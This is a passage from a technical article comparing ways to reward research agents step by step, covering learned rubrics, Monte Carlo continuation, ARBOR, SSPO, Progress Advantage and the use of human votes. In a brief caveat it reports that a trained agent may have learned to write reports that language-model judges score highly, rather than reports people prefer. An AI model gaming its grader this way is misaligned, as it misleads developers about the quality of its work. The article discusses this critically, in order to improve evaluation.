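The team trained a model to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for each question. A judge model then scores both reports on every criterion, and each report's overall score is the weighted average. For the drug question, the rubric might give a weight of 3 to "reports the effect for all patients" and a weight of 1 to "is easy to read". A report that scores 0.2 and 0.9 on these gets 0.375 overall, and one that scores 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.8.

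Experts choose the report they prefer, but they don't write or mark any criteria. The writer receives a reward of +1 if its rubric gives that report the higher score and −1 otherwise. A second reward comes from a model that assesses whether the criteria are relevant and complete, and a penalty applies if the format is wrong. GRPO uses these rewards to compare several rubrics for the same question.

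| Method of choosing the better report | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 compares the reports directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for the question | 60.8% |
| Trained writer, expert preferences only | 64.8% |
| Trained writer, all rewards | 65.7% |

The team held back a tenth of the pairs for this test, so each percentage has a margin of error of about four points. The team treats the experts' 71.4% agreement with each other as a practical ceiling, but the true ceiling is probably higher because the labels are majority votes of three. If the experts erred independently and at the same rate on every pair, a perfect model of their shared preference would match about 92% of the majority votes. The actual figure is lower because some pairs are harder than others.

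#### Training an agent on the rubrics

The team then used the rubrics as the reward to train Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, in a workflow that divides searching and writing between several roles. Training with the learned rubrics raised its score on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 for GPT-5's rubrics and 42.9 for a general rubric. In a simpler workflow, the learned rubrics raised the score from 40.5 to 45.2.

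So a difference of only five points in agreement with experts went with a much larger gain in training. But language models graded the final reports, and another language model applied the rubrics during training, so the agent may have partly learned to write reports that language models score highly. The team did not report a new comparison by the experts, which would have shown whether people preferred the trained agent's reports.

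Rubrics make a single vote on a report more informative, but they apply only to the finished text. A judge with the evidence could use a rubric to penalize the drug report for giving a subgroup's result, but not to reward the agent for opening the trial report at step 4.

### Step signals without human labels

Several methods now produce step signals without asking anyone to judge a step. Most of them need questions with known answers.

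#### Monte Carlo continuation

Monte Carlo continuation measures how promising a step is by having the agent continue from it several times. If six of eight continuations reach the correct answer, the step's score is 0.75. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), reward models trained on such fractions classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% when the fractions were rounded to right or wrong.

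The fractions are noisy. If a step's true chance of success is 50%, eight continuations will give two to six successes 93% of the time. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used the method for software tests. The researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46 (10.2%).

For search agents, the larger problem is the number of extra steps. Continuing a forty-step run eight times after each step would add about 6,200 steps, many of which would call a search engine. In mathematics, the same 2024 study reduced the computation per label by using a binary search to find the first mistake and by reusing continuations. It produced 15 million labels with the same computing power that would otherwise have produced 200,000. But a binary search relies on a run staying bad after its first mistake, and a search agent can recover.

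*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) avoids continuations by having a program check each step. That works for formal logic, but no program can decide whether a press release is a good enough source.

#### ARBOR

In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model develop criteria for good searching while the agent trained. For each question, the model compared the run that produced the best answer with the runner-up and the worst run, then wrote draft criteria about the search process. A draft was kept only if it separated the runs and its scores correlated with answer quality. The model regularly merged the remaining drafts into criteria that apply to any question, such as stopping only when the evidence is sufficient. The program removed a criterion once it no longer separated good runs from bad ones.

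Two of these criteria are active at a time. A judge model compares pairs of runs on each, and the reward becomes:

reward = answer score + 0.1 × (process score − group mean)

This matters most when all runs in a group get the same answer score, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, this happened in 40.7% of groups before the process score and 23.4% after it. In these groups, standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the factor of 0.1, so the process score would have its full effect even when the judge was wrong.

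#### SSPO

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* introduces Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization (SSPO), which gets its signal from the agent's own probabilities. For each training question, a language model collects about five snippets of evidence that support the known answer. When a run fails, SSPO gives a copy of the agent these snippets and the wrong answer, then calculates the probability that the copy assigns to each recorded step.

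The penalty for a step in a failed run is normally multiplied by:

weight = P(step for the agent) / P(step for the informed copy)

A program caps the weight slightly above 1. If the informed copy assigns opening the trial report twice the probability that the agent did, the weight halves the penalty for that step. Steps to which the copy assigns a lower probability than the agent did get a slightly larger penalty. Successful runs are unaffected.

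Training the agent to imitate the informed copy directly did not work. The copy already had the evidence and needed only 3.5 turns per question, compared with 17.7 for the agent, so the agent learned to stop searching too early. Its accuracy on part of BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, was 11.8%, compared with 12.8% for outcome-only training and 14.5% for SSPO at the same stage.

The table compares the final results of ARBOR and SSPO with those of ordinary GRPO. ARBOR's figures are averages over four sets of questions that require combining facts from several pages.

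| Method and test | Outcome-only GRPO | With step signal |
|---|---|---|
| ARBOR, 4B agent | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| ARBOR, 8B agent | 56.9% | 61.1% |
| ARBOR, 14B agent | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| SSPO, 8B agent, BrowseComp | 13.6% | 15.7% |
| SSPO, 8B agent, GAIA | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| SSPO, 8B agent, FRAMES | 69.8% | 73.0% |

The gains are modest but consistent. The same model judged ARBOR's runs in training and graded its answers. ARBOR's gains were smaller, at 1.5 to 2.0 points, when measured by exact matches with the reference answer, which need no judge. SSPO is the better evidence for long searches because its BrowseComp runs averaged 39 turns. It added only about 5% to the computation for each update.

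#### Progress Advantage

Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use a model already trained with reinforcement learning as its own judge. Their score, Progress Advantage, is the implied reward from KTO and DPO, which compares each token's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. They prove that if training reached the best possible policy, this score would equal each action's advantage, up to a constant factor. Real training only approximates that policy. Developers also rarely publish the exact reference model, so the team mostly used the public base model.

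Oh and colleagues used the scores to choose and monitor runs, not to train agents. Across four tool-use benchmarks, using the scores to choose one of eight runs raised the average success rate from 33.1% to 38.8% for one model and from 54.7% to 62.1% for another. None of the benchmarks involves researching text on the web. The closest is WebShop, where agents search a shop for a product. The two models' success rates there rose from 41.6% to 45.0% and from 26.4% to 42.0%. The team chose the best way of averaging the token scores for each task, though a single rule for all tasks also beat the alternatives.

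Progress Advantage measures what training has made more likely, so its scores can reflect mistakes learned in that training. If the drug agent had learned through reinforcement learning to rely on press releases, step 3 would get a high score.

### What human votes could still add

Checking against a known answer can reveal that 2.1 days is wrong, but not whether readers want a list of side effects or how much detail is enough. ARBOR and SSPO require known answers, so they don't directly help with open-ended reports. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a reward model without known answers or step labels, using only a language model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect". It outperformed a standard model judge by up to 15 points at finding the first mistake, but this was in mathematics, where readers' tastes matter little.

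People may also notice useful behaviour that a model would not describe. In the visual search study *HaPRL*, records of human searches improved the agent more than search paths written by a model with access to the answer.

Votes are especially valuable for testing, which needs far fewer of them than training does. If a reward model is 80% accurate, votes on 300 randomly chosen steps are enough to measure its accuracy to within about five percentage points. Kim and colleagues had people do a similar check of the step labels that a language model had written for their search agent, and people agreed with 84% of them. When a stronger model checked the labels, agreement was high for answers (kappa of 0.82), moderate for searches (0.52) and very low for reasoning (0.12). People's time would be best spent checking the reasoning steps, because the low agreement there gives little reason to trust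 either model's labels.

Developers can also use votes to calibrate a reward model's scores. Suppose the model gives 200 random steps a score of about 0.9, but readers approve of only 150 of them. The developer can then treat 0.9 as a 75% chance of approval, give or take six percentage points, without retraining the model. This matters when an agent uses the score to decide whether to continue a line of research or ask for help.

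### Choosing what to label

If people can judge only a few steps, the usual way to choose them is active learning, which selects the steps whose labels are expected to change the model most.

#### Uncertain steps

A reward model that gives a step a 99% chance of approval will learn little from an upvote. Steps scored near 50% are more promising to put to a vote, but the model may have trained on few such steps, or readers may be split. Training several copies of the reward model helps to separate these cases. If some copies give the step 90% and others 10%, a vote should resolve the disagreement. If all give 50%, another vote will probably add little.

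*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses such a group of models on mathematical solutions. It skips the solutions on which the group is confident and sends the rest to a stronger language model for labelling. The same filter could select steps for people to vote on.

#### Decisive steps

The answer depends on some steps more than others. In the drug trajectory, the report's main claim rests on step 5, so a label there is more useful than a label on the first search. A developer can find such steps by tracing each important passage back to its source, or by looking for steps where the estimated chance of success changes sharply. A step where it drops from 70% to 20% is worth checking even if the estimate is rough.

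#### Disagreements between judges

Disagreement between two different kinds of judge can also show where a person is needed. One might check whether the source supports each claim, while another scores the search process. If the first rejects step 5 and the second approves it, a person can check the results table and decide. Cases where a reward model's score conflicts with the final result are useful too, and Lightman and colleagues chose most of their solutions that way.

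None of these methods can catch errors that every judge misses. If every copy of the reward model rates the misread figure as correct with high confidence, no person will label step 5. Part of the labeling budget should therefore go to random steps. A developer might label a random half of the uncertain steps and a random 5% of the rest, then give those labels weights of 2 and 20, respectively. The developer sets these sampling rates and so knows them exactly, unlike the chance that a reader will vote.

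### How few labels might be enough

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many human step votes it takes to improve a text search agent. The closest results come from studies with more careful labels or different tasks. CH-Wang and colleagues improved a small model with comments on only 277 answers, but annotators marked about five disliked passages in each answer. *AgentProcessBench* used labels for 800 trajectories, or about 6,800 steps, to make a model much better at judging steps. The rubric writer was trained on about 4,500 pairs of reports, with three expert judgements per pair.

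These figures suggest that hundreds of detailed comments or thousands of careful labels can be enough when training starts from a capable model. They do not show that 216 casual downvotes are enough. Those downvotes cover three agents and many subjects, and some are probably mistakes.

A developer can find out whether more votes would help a particular agent by training reward models on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 votes and testing each on the same randomly chosen steps. If accuracy is still rising at 2,000, more votes are worth buying. If it has levelled off well below the rate at which readers agree with each other, the developer should first change the question readers are asked or the evidence they can see.
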